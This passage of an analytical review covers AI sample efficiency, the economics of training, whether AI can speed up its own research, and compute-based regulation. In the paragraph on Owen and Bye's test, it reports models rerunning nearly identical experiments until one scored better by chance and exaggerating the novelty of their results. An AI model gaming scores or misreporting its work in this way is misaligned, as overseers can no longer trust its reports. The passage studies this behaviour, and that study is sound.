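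Inborn drives such as curiosity may help people learn, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape them. Developers would have to design or search for substitutes, which would also take compute. The essay concludes that training AGI would probably take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer GPU can provide, and that no major ingredient is missing.

The main disagreement with Byrnes is whether learning from less data has to take more compute. An extreme example of this trade-off is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. It can learn from very little data but would need infinite compute. This example doesn't establish how much compute the brain needs, or that every improvement on today's methods must involve the same trade-off. Filtering out poor text,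 for instance, reduces both the text and the compute needed.

Most of the methods tested fit the essay's account, because data savings beyond those from better settings and a few repeats of the text required more compute. But the largest of those savings was about 13-fold, much smaller than the whole gap. Extending the pattern to the rest of the gap assumes either that unfair comparisons explain most of the remainder or that undiscovered methods will resemble the known ones.

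Teaching an algorithm to drive could test Byrnes's claim that no known algorithm can learn as a person does. The essay estimates about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that practices in its own predictions, could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. This version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. If it worked, Byrnes's claim would look much weaker, and the experiment would indicate how much compute it takes to learn from less data.

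### Paying for training once

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel accepts that models learn inefficiently but thinks they can still be very useful. It can make sense to train a model on every public project on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, because the model then works in billions of sessions. Nobody would train a human programmer who had to read that much to become competent. Many office tasks are common enough for developers to collect examples of them, and AI companies' revenue suggests that this approach is already worth a lot. The LessWrong essay also says that models could automate many jobs quickly even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people.

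The economics depend on how often people need a skill:

uses needed = cost of teaching the skill ÷ saving per use

Suppose 300 experts each spend 40 hours writing examples at $50 an hour, which costs $600,000, and the trained model saves $5 per use. The developer recovers the cost after 120,000 uses. A model built into a popular word processor could reach that number quickly, but an insurer that used one for an unusual type of claim it handles 500 times a year would need 240 years. If the rules for such claims changed every few years, the developer would also have to pay for new examples.

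Patel expects models to struggle in jobs, such as software engineering, that regularly involve unfamiliar problems. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote the essay.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) is more pessimistic about how quickly developers can add skills. Reed argues that models get good at what they can practice, and that for most jobs the available text describes the work without recording how anyone did it. For example, a model that has read a lot of advice about the card game Dominion can write convincingly about strategy and still play badly. Programming is an exception because the available text includes code, which is the work itself.

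On this view, better sample efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data to learn from. Simulations don't help either, because the success of a product or a political campaign depends on how customers or voters react, and nobody knows that in advance. An AI system improving itself inside a data center could keep improving its test scores without getting much better at the real work. As an existing example, Reed cites SWE-bench, the set of software bugs that Luo and colleagues also used, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

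A result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) fits Reed's argument. Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the top two on its capability index, and none met its standard for employees. But this is evidence from one small employer, and the test doesn't measure how quickly the models would improve if they could practice there.

### Whether AI could improve its own learning

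To automate jobs that need fast learning, AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work out how to make models more sample-efficient. Patel leaves open whether models that learn slowly can do this. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that they probably can.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and each generation is better at improving the next. According to Forethought, a shortage of data need not prevent this, because software progress reduces both the compute and the data needed for a given capability, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Eventually the AI systems would find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work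 for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience in each occupation to learn from.

Forethought expects data to slow this process. Developers now improve their data largely with the help of human experts, such as former bankers paid to build financial models. Once AI is better than the best people, it will have to create better examples than any that exist, which takes more thought and compute.

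New methods will also lack the millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that taught models about current ones. An AI system might invent a successor to the Transformer and then be worse at using it than at using the Transformer. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Developers could make up for this disadvantage by generating many varied examples of the new method in use.

Progress can still accelerate despite these problems. Suppose that three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If data problems make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process.

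This conclusion depends on the handicap staying about the same. If it doubled with every improvement, each of the three would take 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Forethought expects a constant handicap because every new method starts without human writing about it. That is plausible, but nobody has observed several such improvements in a row.

Forethought takes one obstacle more seriously: some improvements work only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Progress accelerates if *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is above 1. If algorithms improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of *r* would also halve, so 1.6 would become 0.8 and there would be no explosion. Forethought considers this very plausible but classes it as a shortage of compute,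 since more data wouldn't fix it.

Reed doubts that AIs doing research in a data center could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test algorithms on. Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks don't. AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess and Go, and the Transformer, first used for text, also works on images and sound. The human brain evolved for life on the savanna, yet it can learn physics. Developers could therefore design an algorithm on mathematics and code, then test it on computer games, accounting software and a few real jobs.

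These examples make transfer look easier than it is, because methods that worked on one task and failed elsewhere rarely become famous. The Transformer also spread to new kinds of data without coming close to a person's sample efficiency. Still, digital tasks are varied enough that an algorithm that learned all of them quickly would have a good chance of learning many office jobs. Reed's objection is stronger for work that depends on other people's reactions, because even a fast learner has to gather experience of those reactions.

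### What AI has done for AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on AI speeding up AI research. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

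The estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

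Reasoning models could explain some of the speedup. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But METR's baseline, which runs from March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the early reasoning models, so reasoning models can't easily account for all of the change since then.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Capability depends on both training compute and software. If software normally contributes half to two thirds of the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Software progress in turn takes both research labor and chips for experiments. If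 the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling it on the same chips takes nine times the labor:

3<sup>2</sup> = 9

Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speedup.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less of the credit. When researchers work faster, their company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress depends on both:

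software progress ∝ labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If labor and research compute grew in the same proportion, labor would account for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, which is consistent with Tadepalli's estimate of under half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because chips used for experiments are a separate input.

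Forecasters had expected a smaller speedup this year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Extending the trend would put AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away, and METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a trend based on well-specified tasks may not extend to the harder parts of research.

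The speedup also doesn't show that AI has made models better learners. Scores can rise because of better data or more reinforcement learning, as they did in 2024 and 2025. Forethought's forecast depends on whether AI can invent new ways of learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested this directly.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours, or 125 GPU-days, to develop a new training technique. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The test is unusually relevant because Forethought lists a closely related approach among its routes to better sample efficiency.

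Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated the novelty of their work. Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data did better but still fell short of the human method. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding that method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up.

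The test covers only one invention, and a published success is a hard standard because most human research projects also fail to produce one. But the test does show that these models needed close supervision. A company running thousands of such projects would have to check which reported improvements were real.

AI does better when someone else has set the goal. Owen and Bye note that it can already do software engineering for AI research, create datasets and work towards a better score on a set measure. They also expect recent models would score far better on their own test than models from a year earlier.

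Inefficient learners can therefore already speed up parts of the search for better methods, but they haven't shown that they can find a better method unaided. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

### Rules that count operations

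Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 fall below California's threshold, but a developer that has trained one larger model still has duties under the law.

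If Byrnes is right, such thresholds would miss the most dangerous system. At his upper limit for the brain's arithmetic, twenty years comes to 6.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about 1/160 of the EU's threshold. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups worldwide to be able to train superintelligence once the method is known, so monitoring every large data center would help governments only slightly. He also worries that campaigns against language models let researchers who are developing a replacement present their own work as the safer alternative.

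The LessWrong essay gives more support to compute rules, since it argues that more efficient learners will still need a lot of training compute. But its lower limit, a thousand times what a gaming GPU can do in a year at full speed, is about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below both thresholds. The essay is also more tentative about inference, because a finished model might fit on a consumer GPU even if its training needed a data center.

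In Bouchard's view, a larger training run brings AGI little closer, so the case for a threshold would have to rest on other harms. If followers can copy a leading model's abilities by training on its answers, as in Patel's account, a threshold that covers the leader may miss the followers. The number of copies in use may then matter as much as the compute used to train them.

A software intelligence explosion would be an even harder case, because capability would rise while training runs stayed about the same size. Tadepalli favors rules that restrict research compute, which would cover experiments as well as final runs. Reed thinks policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do internally. If models need real-world practice, organizations that hold records of real work have more bargaining power than they realize, and governments could watch for new abilities as companies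 deploy models industry by industry.

Regulators could also track the pace of progress directly. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. It applies when the company observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Such a rule could catch a breakthrough that needed little compute, but only if someone in the company, or with access to it, measured progress honestly and in time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Based on METR's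 assessment, Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.
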